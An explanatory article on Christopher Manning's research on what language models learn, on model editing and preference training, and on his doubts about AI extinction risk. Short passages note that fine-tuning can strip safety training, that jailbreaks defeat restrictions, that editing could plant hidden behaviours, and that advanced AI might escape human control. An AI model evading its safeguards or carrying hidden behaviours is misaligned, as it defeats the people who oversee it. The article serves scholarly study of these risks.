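# Christopher Manning's views on AI extinction risk and AI regulation

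## Manning's work on what language models learn, up to 2022

Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics and computer science at Stanford University, rejects the warning that artificial intelligence (AI) may soon wipe out humanity. He accepts that AI carries risks and that language models (neural networks trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, write and follow instructions) are a major advance. But he doubts that AI poses an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. According to some accounts, he also cautions against early regulation.

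In the years before ChatGPT, Manning gathered evidence that language models learn grammar without being taught it, and in 2022 he argued in print that they also learn meanings. People who dismiss extinction warnings often do so because they think these models understand nothing, a view Manning does not share.

Manning, an Australian-American, studied mathematics, computer science and linguistics at the Australian National University and took his doctorate in linguistics at Stanford in 1994. He taught at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Sydney, then returned to Stanford in 1999. He co-wrote two widely used textbooks, *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* (1999) with Hinrich Schütze and *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2008) with Schütze and Prabhakar Raghavan. He founded the Stanford NLP Group, which works on natural language processing, the branch of computing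 that deals with human language. Its free software includes CoreNLP and Stanza, which mark up text with parts of speech, grammar and names, and GloVe, which turns words into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. He directed the Stanford AI Laboratory from 2018 to 2025. He also holds commercial posts. In October 2026 the government of South Australia named him to its royal commission, a formal public inquiry, into AI.

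Manning disagrees with Noam Chomsky, who held that children are born with much of the structure of grammar. Manning thinks people learn language from data, and that its regularities are matters of probability more than hard rules. He still argued for designing more built-in structure into neural networks in a 2018 debate at Stanford with Yann LeCun of Facebook, who regarded such structure as a necessary evil. Later that year Google released BERT, a language model with no grammar built in, and the question became whether BERT had learned some by itself.

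### The structural probe

Google's engineers trained BERT mainly by hiding words in about 3.3 billion words of English text and adjusting the network until it guessed the hidden words well. They did not give it any sentence diagrams. The usual next step was fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with their answers. Manning and his students wanted to know what BERT had learned before fine-tuning. They could examine it because it was an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

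In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) built a probe, a small model trained to extract a property from another model's internal activity. They used it to look for whole grammatical trees, in which every word except one is linked to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb or an adjective to its noun.

BERT turns each word *i* of a sentence into a vector hᵢ (1,024 numbers in the larger version) that also reflects the words around it. The vector has to carry all sorts of information, so there is no reason for the raw distance between two vectors to follow the grammar. Hewitt and Manning therefore multiply every vector by a single matrix B, which can stretch some directions and flatten others, and only then measure the squared distance between two words:

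(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The researchers train a single matrix, B, for all sentences and leave BERT unchanged. They use the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences whose grammar linguists annotated by hand. For each pair of words in a sentence, they count the links on the path between them in the annotated tree and find the difference between that count and the squared distance computed with B. They add up these differences, divide by the square of the sentence's length so that long sentences do not dominate, and adjust B to reduce the total.

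Hewitt's explainer of the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." In the written order, *store* is right next to *was*, and *chef* is six words away from it. In the syntax tree, a single link joins *chef* to *was*, because the chef was the one out of food. *Store* is four links from *was*, on a path through *to*, *went* and *chef*.

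A good B must therefore produce squared distances of 1, 4 and 3. Two dimensions are enough for this. If *was* is at (0, 0), *chef* at (1, 0) and *store* at (1, √3), the squared distance is 1 from *was* to *chef*, 3 from *chef* to *store*, and 1 + 3 = 4 from *was* to *store*. If B instead left *store* and *was* at a squared distance of 2.5, the shortfall of 1.5 would count toward the total that training minimizes.

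To score the result, Hewitt and Manning took sentences that had not been used to train B, connected all the words in each with the shortest possible set of links, and counted how many links matched the human tree. They also trained a second matrix so that the squared length of each word's vector matched its depth in the tree, which let them guess the word at the top. The table includes ELMo, a slightly older language model.

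| What the probe had to work with | Links correct | Top word found |
|---|---|---|
| Words simply chained left to right | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, no context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors passed through an untrained, random network | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The random network in the table is the baseline. It has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but is untrained, so its score shows how well a probe can do from word identity and position alone. ELMo's training adds 17 points to that score, and BERT-large scores nearly 23 points higher than the random network. Hewitt and Manning also found that B could reduce the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions with no loss of accuracy, so the tree occupies a fairly small part of the space. These results are for English only,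 and the links have no direction or grammatical label.

### What the attention heads pick out

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, including Manning, studied the same question without training a probe for most of their tests. BERT computes each word's new vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors in the text. The smaller version has 144 attention heads, components that each compute their own weights. The researchers treated the other word that a head weighted most heavily as that head's prediction.

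One attention head connects direct objects to their verbs 86.8 percent of the time. The best fixed rule, picking the word two places to the left, is right 40.0 percent of the time. Another head connects *the* and *a* to their nouns 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for the best fixed rule. A third connects a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of it 65 percent of the time, close to the 69 percent of a hand-written rule system. The first two heads beat the fixed rules by more than 40 points, which is too much to be luck, even though some of the 144 heads would match some relation by chance.

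Other relations came out much weaker. For noun compounds, the best head barely beats the fixed rule, 70.4 percent to 70.2. No single head captures grammar in general, and the best gets 34.5 percent of all links right, against 26.3 for the rule. Whatever grammatical information BERT has is spread across its heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a small probe to combine all the heads, using word vectors to help choose between them, it reached 77 percent. Perhaps their most persuasive observation is a smaller one about possessives. One head picks out the *'s* itself, whereas a model that had copied the human annotators' conventions would pick the noun before it.

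In 2020 Manning, Clark, Hewitt and two colleagues brought both lines of work together in "Emergent Linguistic Structure in Artificial Neural Networks Trained by Self-Supervision", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In self-supervised training, a network guesses words that have been hidden in a text, and its guesses are checked against the original. Manning and his colleagues concluded that this training is enough for a network to learn major parts of sentence structure that no one had labelled for it.

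### Did the probe find the tree or learn it?

B is trained on human-annotated trees, so the probe may have learned the grammar from them, with BERT supplying only the identity of the words.

Hewitt and his Stanford colleague Percy Liang devised a test for that in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so *cat* might always be number 17. No language model can have encoded those labels, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them. The gap between the probe's scores on the real task and the random one, called its selectivity, indicates how far to trust the probe.

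In labelling parts of speech, a simple linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on a version with random labels. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have achieved most of its score by memorizing. The problem was worse for links between words, where the larger probe scored slightly higher on random labels (93.0 percent) than on English grammar (92.3 percent).

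Hewitt and Liang ran these tests on ELMo with other probes, so their results don't directly assess the structural probe. But the structural probe is linear, and linear probes did best in their tests. Its baselines also provide some of the same check. A probe that could learn parsing from the training trees alone should have succeeded on the random network too, but the structural probe reached only 59.8 percent there. That seems a good answer to the worry. The control task is also disputed as a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that *love* can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, whereas a control task always gives it the same label. The ideal solver of such a task therefore only memorises, and the task no longer resembles language.

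A smaller gap remains, which Hewitt concedes in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. A probe shows that its user can extract grammar from a model by that particular method, but not that the model has learned grammar. It also does not show that BERT uses the tree when it predicts a word.

### Meaning as a matter of degree

Manning met real opposition when he moved from claims about grammar to claims about meaning, a step he took in a few paragraphs of *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*. He grants that there are reasons to wonder whether language models understand anything or are "very elaborate rewriting systems, bereft of meaning". On the dominant account in linguistics and philosophy, a word's meaning is the set of things in the world it describes, so a model trained only on text would seem to lack meaning. A rival account, distributional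 semantics, equates a word's meaning with a description of the contexts where it appears.

Manning suggests that meaning comes from the network of connections between a piece of language and other things, "whether they be objects in the world or other linguistic forms". On this view, understanding a word is a matter of degree, and a denser network gives a better grasp of it.

His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and someone who has also heard one has a richer idea. Someone who has only been told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe can still link the word to India, reeds and music. Another person might know the word only from a passage in a novel, where shehnai players sit at the entrance to a house and Bikash Babu hates the noise but wants to satisfy the groom's family. That reader knows less about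 the instrument but knows something about its place in a wedding that someone who has held one may not.

Manning concludes that, on this definition, "there can be no doubt that pretrained language models learn meanings". His conclusion depends heavily on the definition, because if connections between words count as meaning, a system that has absorbed billions of them has some meaning almost automatically. Manning adds that what the models know is often very incomplete and that they need other sensory data.

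### The octopus

He was answering Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University, whose *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, and intents concern things outside language. They argue that training on text supplies the expressions but not the intents, however much text is used.

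Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is brilliant at statistics, and in time it predicts one speaker's replies so well that it cuts the line and takes that speaker's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what a stick is. GPT-2, a language model of the time, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

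Like Manning, Bender and Koller accept that models learn a good deal of linguistic form, and they cite the structural probe. They also allow that BERT has learned "something about meaning", in the sense of an incomplete reflection of it. Both sides therefore agree that the model captures relations between words, but they disagree about whether those relations are part of meaning or only reflect it. Bender and Koller reply to critics of their definition that leaving out the link to the world ignores what language is for. Manning answers that they treat understanding as all or nothing, when it is partial for people too.

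The shehnai example does not fully support Manning's argument. The reader of the novel already knows from life what pipes and houses are and can use that knowledge to understand the new word, while the octopus has no such knowledge to draw on. Bender and Koller borrow a closer comparison from Stevan Harnad, in which a person who speaks no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary.

The octopus story has been a poor forecast. Current models give sensible advice about bears and can work out what a short program will print, both of which Bender and Koller thought a text-only system could not learn to do. Their argument in principle is harder to refute with these examples, because current models also train on images, human ratings and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller had already allowed that such data might supply some meaning.

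Bender and Manning debated this on a conference panel in July 2022. According to *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a *New York Magazine* profile of Bender, they first disagreed about how children learn language. Bender said that children learn it in relationship with caregivers, and Manning said that their learning is "self-supervised", like a language model's. Bender's paper with Koller cites an experiment that supports her view, in which infants who heard Mandarin from a live speaker learned to tell its sounds apart, but those who heard it on television did not. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found that self-supervised networks develop speech sounds, word meanings and syntax along a path broadly like a child's, but need 100 to 10,000 times as much data. Evidently, self-supervision can produce these parts of language,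 but children have some further help in learning them.

Neither has changed position much since. Weil mistakenly credits Manning with proposing distributional semantics, which his essay treats as the field's existing practice, but she did get him to admit that defining meaning is "difficult". Bender (2024) told an audience of linguists that the distribution of words gives clues to similarity of meaning but "nothing like understanding". She held to that view in the Computer History Museum's public debate *Parrots vs. Sparks* against the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who thought understanding was "in the eye of the beholder".

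Anyone who agrees with Bender that language models understand nothing has a quick reason to dismiss extinction warnings, since a system without understanding seems unlikely to take over the world. Manning gave up that argument in 2022.

### What he expected of general AI

In the same essay, Manning forecast that a small number of "foundation models" would take over most information processing and perhaps the control of robots. He and more than a hundred colleagues had proposed the term in a 2021 Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, for large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. He expected them to be expensive to train but easy to adapt, possibly just by giving them instructions.

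He saw risks in that. The few groups able to build such models might gain excessive power, any bias in a model would reach a great many users, and the size of the models and their training data would make it hard to tell whether a model was safe for a given use. He did not list human extinction among the risks. He thought the models would probably stay limited and fall short of people at careful reasoning about logic and about cause and effect, though in the coming decade they would give people their "first glimpses of a more general form of artificial intelligence".

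Manning was right that one model would do many jobs on request, but his prediction about reasoning has not held up. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist writing in the same journal, notes that OpenAI's o1 scored among the top 0.1 percent of American high school students on a hard mathematics contest in December 2024, and that GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on it a year later. He also notes that o1 could not play tic-tac-toe and that GPT-5.2 got less than 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders, so the ability was very uneven. Models have improved considerably at mathematics since then. If Manning's calm about extinction in 2022 was based even partly on his forecast about reasoning (the essay does not connect the two), he now needs other reasons for it.

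## Changing what a trained model knows and does, 2021 to 2025

From 2021 Manning co-wrote a series of papers on correcting language models after training. The papers give practical reasons for doing this: models make mistakes, their facts go out of date, and people can put them to harmful uses. The papers are weak evidence of Manning's personal views, because none is about extinction and he is not the first author of any. They do show how far developers can correct a model's behaviour. Further training can change a model's general habits a lot, but precise corrections have worked much better in laboratory tests than in realistic use.

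### Rewriting a fact inside the model

A language model trained in 2019 may still name Theresa May as UK prime minister after Boris Johnson has replaced her. Retraining a large model to fix one answer is expensive. Fine-tuning it on the corrected answer is cheap but tends to overfit, so the model may get a reworded question wrong or change its answers on other subjects. Model editing means changing a trained model's answer on one matter without changing the others. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) aimed to let developers and users edit very large models this way with a single example.

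Their method, MEND, starts from the change that ordinary fine-tuning would make. Fine-tuning computes a gradient, a table showing how much changing each weight (adjustable number) in a layer would change the error. A layer that turns 10,000 numbers into 10,000 others has a hundred million weights, so its gradient has a hundred million entries. Even a simple network to improve such a gradient could need about two trillion parameters.

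For a single word of text, all hundred million entries in the table can be computed from two lists of 10,000 numbers. One list, u, holds the numbers entering the layer. The other, δ, holds how much the error changes with each number leaving it. The weight in row *i* and column *j* multiplies input uⱼ and adds the result to output *i*, so its entry in the gradient is δᵢuⱼ. If u is (1, 2) and δ is (3, 5), the rows of the table are (3, 6) and (5, 10). For a longer text, the gradient is the sum of one such table per word, and MEND treats each table separately.

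A small editor network takes u and δ and returns altered lists, ũ and δ̃. Their product is the edit, and the layer's new weights are

W̃ = W − α δ̃ ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size. Mitchell and colleagues train the editor networks on many practice edits, with two losses:

Lₑ = −log p_edited(y′ | x′)

L_loc = KL( p_original(· | x_loc) ‖ p_edited(· | x_loc) )

Lₑ is small when the edited model gives the new answer y′ to a rewording x′ of the question. L_loc measures how much the edit changes the model's answers to an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for. Training minimises 0.1 Lₑ + L_loc and does not change the original model, which stays the same until someone applies an edit.

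In a demonstration, the researchers edited a small question-answering model to answer "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with Boris Johnson. The model then also answered "Who is the UK PM?" with Johnson instead of Theresa May, and it still named Narendra Modi as prime minister of India. An edit that corrected the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador spread too far, and the model named him as vice president too. The researchers' tests did not cover what an edit implies, such as whether Boris Johnson is a private citizen.

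On the largest model tested, with 11 billion parameters, MEND's edits succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for plain fine-tuning and 4 percent for an earlier learned editor. MEND's lead over fine-tuning was much larger on a model with 2.8 billion parameters (88 percent to 58), so it is not obvious that its added complexity is worthwhile on the largest models, where editing matters most. Applying more edits together also lowered MEND's success rate, which fell on a much smaller model from 98 percent for one edit to 67 percent for 125.

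### Keeping corrections outside the model

A year later, much the same team tried editing a model without changing its weights. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) suspected that a gradient is a poor guide to which other questions an edit should affect. Their second method, SERAC, stores each correction as text.

To update a model's answer about who is the UK prime minister, a user adds "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" to a memory. For each new question, a classifier estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If no probability reaches one half, the original model answers. Otherwise a second, smaller model receives the question with the best-matching edit and answers as if the edit were true. This second model should therefore answer "false" to "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", although that question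 looks different from the stored one. The original model is unchanged, so without the memory it would still answer "Theresa May".

On a test that included such implied facts, SERAC succeeded 91 percent of the time with ten edits at once, and MEND 48 percent. SERAC changed 3 percent of the answers to similar questions that the edits should not have affected, compared with about 26 percent for MEND. SERAC's performance barely dropped at 75 edits, when MEND had nearly stopped working.

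SERAC also accepts instructions about opinions. A chatbot that had called vaccines "bad" began to call them "great" after the researchers gave it the edit "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive". The same procedure made its statements about bananas negative. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that people could misuse editing, and in the MEND paper they warn that a model's maintainers could use it to plant hidden behaviours.

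SERAC depends on its classifier, which in a fact-checking test was right on just 71 percent of the claims that were closely related to a correction but unaffected by it. Anyone with a copy of the original model can also run it without the memory. That hardly matters when the correction updates the name of a prime minister, but it would matter a great deal if the correction were meant to prevent harm.

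### Edits in realistic use

Researchers kept reporting nearly perfect scores for editing methods until Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six of them, including MEND, in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They used ordinary questions that the models had answered wrongly. The methods' average success rate was about 96 percent under the usual evaluation and 38.5 percent in realistic use.

Most of the difference arises because the usual evaluation leaks the right answer in two ways. The first is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct words so far and asks only for the next. If an edited model would still begin its answer with "Theresa", the tester marks that word wrong, supplies "Boris" and asks for the next word. If the model then produces "Johnson", it gets half marks for an answer it would never have given. The second is that the tester cuts the answer off at the length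 of the correct one, which hides any extra text. Edited models often run on, and one that should have answered "April 1st" continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

MEND fell from 94 to 33 percent on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and from 90 to 54 percent on Mistral, another open-weight model. The average of 38.5 percent slightly understates how well most methods did, because one scored only 1 percent. But even the best method on Llama 2, a form of fine-tuning, reached only 61 percent.

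Yang and colleagues then applied 1,000 edits one after another, as someone maintaining a model might. Average success dropped to about 10 percent and MEND's to zero, though its designers mainly intended it for single edits or single batches. The edits also damaged many unrelated answers. The six methods did not include SERAC, so its better results have not been tested this way. The evidence on editing weights is now fairly discouraging. Developers can often change a fact, but they cannot count on the change to hold in conversation or after later edits.

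### Making misuse expensive

Correcting a model is even harder when its user wants it to do harm. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) suggest that a government might use an open-weight model to identify dissidents, or that someone could use one to design chemical weapons. They find a gap in every existing safeguard. Export controls on chips do not stop people from adapting a finished model, because this takes little compute. Restricted access fails once a model leaks, as Meta's first Llama did. Licences need someone to enforce them, and fine-tuning can remove safety training.

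They also considered regulation, writing that if people regularly adapt open models for harm, "the pendulum of regulation could swing toward the more restrictive regime". They wanted to give regulators and developers another option that could make open release safer. They present it as a supplement to access controls and other safeguards.

Their proposal is to train a model so that adapting it to a chosen harmful task costs as much as starting from nothing. At each step of training, the method simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for several rounds. It then adjusts the model's starting weights to reduce

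(loss on the desired task) − (average loss on the harmful task after the simulated fine-tuning)

Subtracting the harmful loss pushes training toward starting weights from which an attacker's fine-tuning works poorly, and the other term keeps the model useful. Just removing the harmful information would not be enough, because an attacker could restore it by fine-tuning.

Henderson and colleagues tested this once, using professional biographies and BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the "harmful" task was to identify their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even an untrained network could learn the gender task from ten examples. The attacker then had 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings. It did about as well with the protected model as with a randomly initialised one,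 so the protected model's earlier training had not helped the attacker. A simpler method without the simulated fine-tuning had no visible effect.

This result is neat but far from a working safeguard. The developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data for it, which is a problem when the task is making a nerve agent. The attacker in the experiment had little data and used ordinary fine-tuning, but a real attacker could gather more data or try other methods. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether honest users could still adapt the model to tasks outside its training. They call the work "only a first step" and warn against overconfidence in it.

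### Training on preferences

The most successful idea in this series changes a model's general behaviour instead of single answers. Developers already did this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found this procedure complicated and often unstable and wanted a simpler one. They also wanted better control over which parts of a model's knowledge appear in its answers. They point out that a model's knowledge should cover a misconception that half of all people share, but that the model should not assert it half the time.

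Their method, known as DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the model that best balances reward against the penalty satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, π_ref is the same probability in the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) would be very expensive to calculate, but it depends only on the question, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same question. The reward model is then unnecessary, because the language model's own probabilities can stand in for it. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the rejected one, the loss for each pair is

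L = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose β is 0.5 and training has raised the probability of the preferred answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowered that of the rejected one from 0.6 to 0.3. The ratios of new to old probability are 2 and ½, and their natural logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693. The difference is 1.386, and multiplying it by β gives 0.693. σ(0.693) is ⅔, so the loss is −log ⅔, or about 0.41. Before training, both ratios were 1, which gives σ(0) = ½ and a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.1, the same shift in probabilities would have reduced the loss only to 0.63, so with a smaller β the model has to move further from its starting point to reach the same loss.

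In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. Human judges comparing the two methods directly chose DPO 58 percent of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would behave on much larger ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training considerably simpler to implement and more stable.

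Because people can prefer a false answer, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO with preferences based on accuracy, without human labels. They had a model write several answers to each prompt, such as a request for a short biography, and used GPT-3.5 to split each answer into single claims. In one version, a program checked the claims against Wikipedia. In the other, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, the model answered it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer served as a measure of the model's confidence. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they marked the one with the higher average score as preferred.

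With the Wikipedia version, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an error rate 58 percent lower than Meta's own chat version on biographies and 40 percent lower on medical questions. The average biography contained 2.0 false claims instead of 6.4, but also slightly fewer true ones, 17.1 instead of 19.0. Human checkers confirmed a similar gain on the older Llama 1, whose biographies went from 58 to 85 percent accurate. The confidence version, which used no outside source of facts, did less well but still beat Meta's chat model on both tasks.

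That last result suggests the model already had some internal indication of which claims were shaky, and that training used it. Relying on this indication probably also limits the method, since a model can be consistently wrong. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports a compatible result. Fine-tuning on facts a model already knew well made it more accurate, while fine-tuning on facts it had barely learned made it wrongly answer some questions it could otherwise have gotten right.

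### Steering from the inside

Prompting and fine-tuning remain the usual ways to control a model, but users can bypass them with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions). Neither method shows what is happening inside the network. Researchers have therefore tried to steer models by changing their internal vectors directly.

*ReFT* (2024), from much the same Stanford group as the benchmark described below, introduced a trainable way to do so. It freezes the model's weights and learns a small change to the vector h at chosen words and layers:

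Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R picks out a few directions, and Wh + b gives the new values along them. For example, if h is (3, 5), R picks out the first number, and the learned value is 7, then the vector becomes (7, 5). This version, LoReFT, trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that learns a compact correction to the weights. LoReFT matched or beat LoRA on most of the group's tests.

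Many safety researchers hoped for more from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Software then labels each entry with the concept it seems to stand for, and researchers can add an entry to the model's vectors to bring that concept into the model's answers.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), again including Manning, compared such techniques with prompting and fine-tuning. They regard fine control of a model's output as essential for safety and reliability, and no benchmark had compared all these methods directly. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two of Google's Gemma 2 models work each one into their replies to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and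 for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which gives low ratings extra weight. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives 0. A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
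| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new variant of ReFT | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average vectors with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Sparse autoencoders did badly on both tests, and prompting beat them on about 94 percent of the concepts. The linear probe's scores are more surprising, because it detects concepts almost as well as anything in the table yet is nearly useless for steering. It is the same general kind of tool as the one that had found grammar in BERT. Evidently, being able to read a property out of a model does not mean one can use that property to control the model. Even prompting, the best method, scored less than half the maximum.

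Wu and colleagues concede that poor automatic labels account for some of the sparse autoencoders' failure. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and name the dictionary entries, and sparse autoencoders then steered nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. But LoRA had scored well below prompting, so telling the model what to do probably still works better than sparse autoencoders.

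## His response to extinction warnings and calls for regulation, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in early May to warn about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

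Manning posted his disagreement at about that time. A week after the statement, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, summarised the post in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his newsletter's readers. According to Ng, Manning pointed out that the AI community has a large, quiet majority who build useful software, do not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd" and believe that the risks can be mitigated. The wording is Ng's and may differ in tone from Manning's.

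Manning made two separate claims, one about what most practitioners think and one about whether the risks are manageable. In lectures the following year, he also presented the argument that some people who raise the alarm have ulterior motives.

### Is there a quiet majority?

Ng gave no figures for the majority. The largest survey from that period is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (January 2024). Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues and got 2,778 replies in autumn 2023, a response rate of about 15 percent. Respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 10 percent when the question specified that humans had failed to control the AI. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents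 gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

Manning was right if he meant that most researchers are broadly optimistic. But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent does not think the danger is imaginary, and could sign the Center for AI Safety's statement without contradiction, since it gives no probability. The survey is an imperfect test because it covers people who publish research papers, whereas Manning was talking about people who build software. Those who replied may also have been unusually interested in the subject, and the survey is now three years old.

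Dividing the field into a loud camp and a quiet majority is rather crude. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas examine the supposed conflict between "AI Ethics", which focuses on present harms such as discrimination, and "AI Safety", which focuses on powerful future systems. They find that different questions divide people differently, such as whether open models are dangerous and whether AI companies have too much power. Security professionals, investors and open-source programmers fit neither stereotype. The three writers do, however, describe how a quiet majority could arise if people keep their opinions to themselves because each thinks nobody else shares them.

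An interview Manning gave three weeks before the extinction statement offers a further reason not to rely much on a head count. In *The future of computational linguistics*, an episode of Stanford Engineering's *The Future of Everything Podcast*, the host asked him whether ChatGPT had surprised people in the field or was the predictable result of their research. "It was a shocking surprise," Manning said. He said that until about 2017 researchers used language models for low-level jobs such as making text fluent, and that no one thought they would be the way to achieve language understanding. If nearly the whole field failed to foresee that, its majority opinion about future developments deserves only moderate weight.

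### Can the risks be kept in check?

Manning said on the podcast that researchers did not have a very good idea how to stop language models from making things up. The models do this because they are designed to continue a text with whatever is most plausible. He expected engineers to reduce the problem gradually but thought a real solution would need a new architecture. He pointed out that a model can often identify, when asked, which parts of its answer are made up. Later that year, he and his colleagues used a related signal, the consistency of a model's repeated answers, in the factuality training described in the previous section, which reduced errors.

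So engineers can reduce some failures without fully understanding them, but the extinction warnings concern systems that people cannot control at all. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who worry about this say that AI's capabilities grow at an unpredictable pace and that there is no way to ensure its goals are compatible with human ones. They complain that critics dismiss the danger without sound arguments.

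In his late 2024 talk *Generative AI*, Manning included a slide titled "Perfect control is not needed for Gen AI to be valuable and safe". He argued that humanity has ample experience of controlling things "far more powerful than any single person", such as corporations and nation states. He cited dogs as valuable and mostly safe even though nobody fully controls them. He added that AI will help with "the real risks to humanity", such as climate change and pandemics.

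He is surely right that people live safely with many things they control imperfectly. It is less clear that the comparison extends to very advanced AI. A corporation is more powerful than any one person but much less powerful than everyone else together, and it consists of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse orders. Nation states fought two world wars, so the record of human control over them is mixed. A dog is weaker than the people around it, and thousands of years of breeding have made it tame.

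Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a harder problem in his US Senate testimony in July 2023. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, he asks how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He was not replying to Manning, but his question shows where they differ, because by "us" he means humanity as a whole, while Manning's comparison is with a single person. Manning's examples are reassuring if AI systems stay weaker than human institutions taken together, but they have little bearing if AI systems become stronger, because humanity has never had to control anything like that.

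In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine, Blake Richards and colleagues give a better reason to think Russell's case will not arise soon. They argue that a rogue superintelligence would run into many physical limits, and that researchers could reduce the danger at several natural checkpoints by working on present, tangible problems. They conclude that extinction by this route is extremely unlikely. But their argument depends on somebody noticing trouble at a checkpoint and acting on it, which is harder when companies are racing each other.

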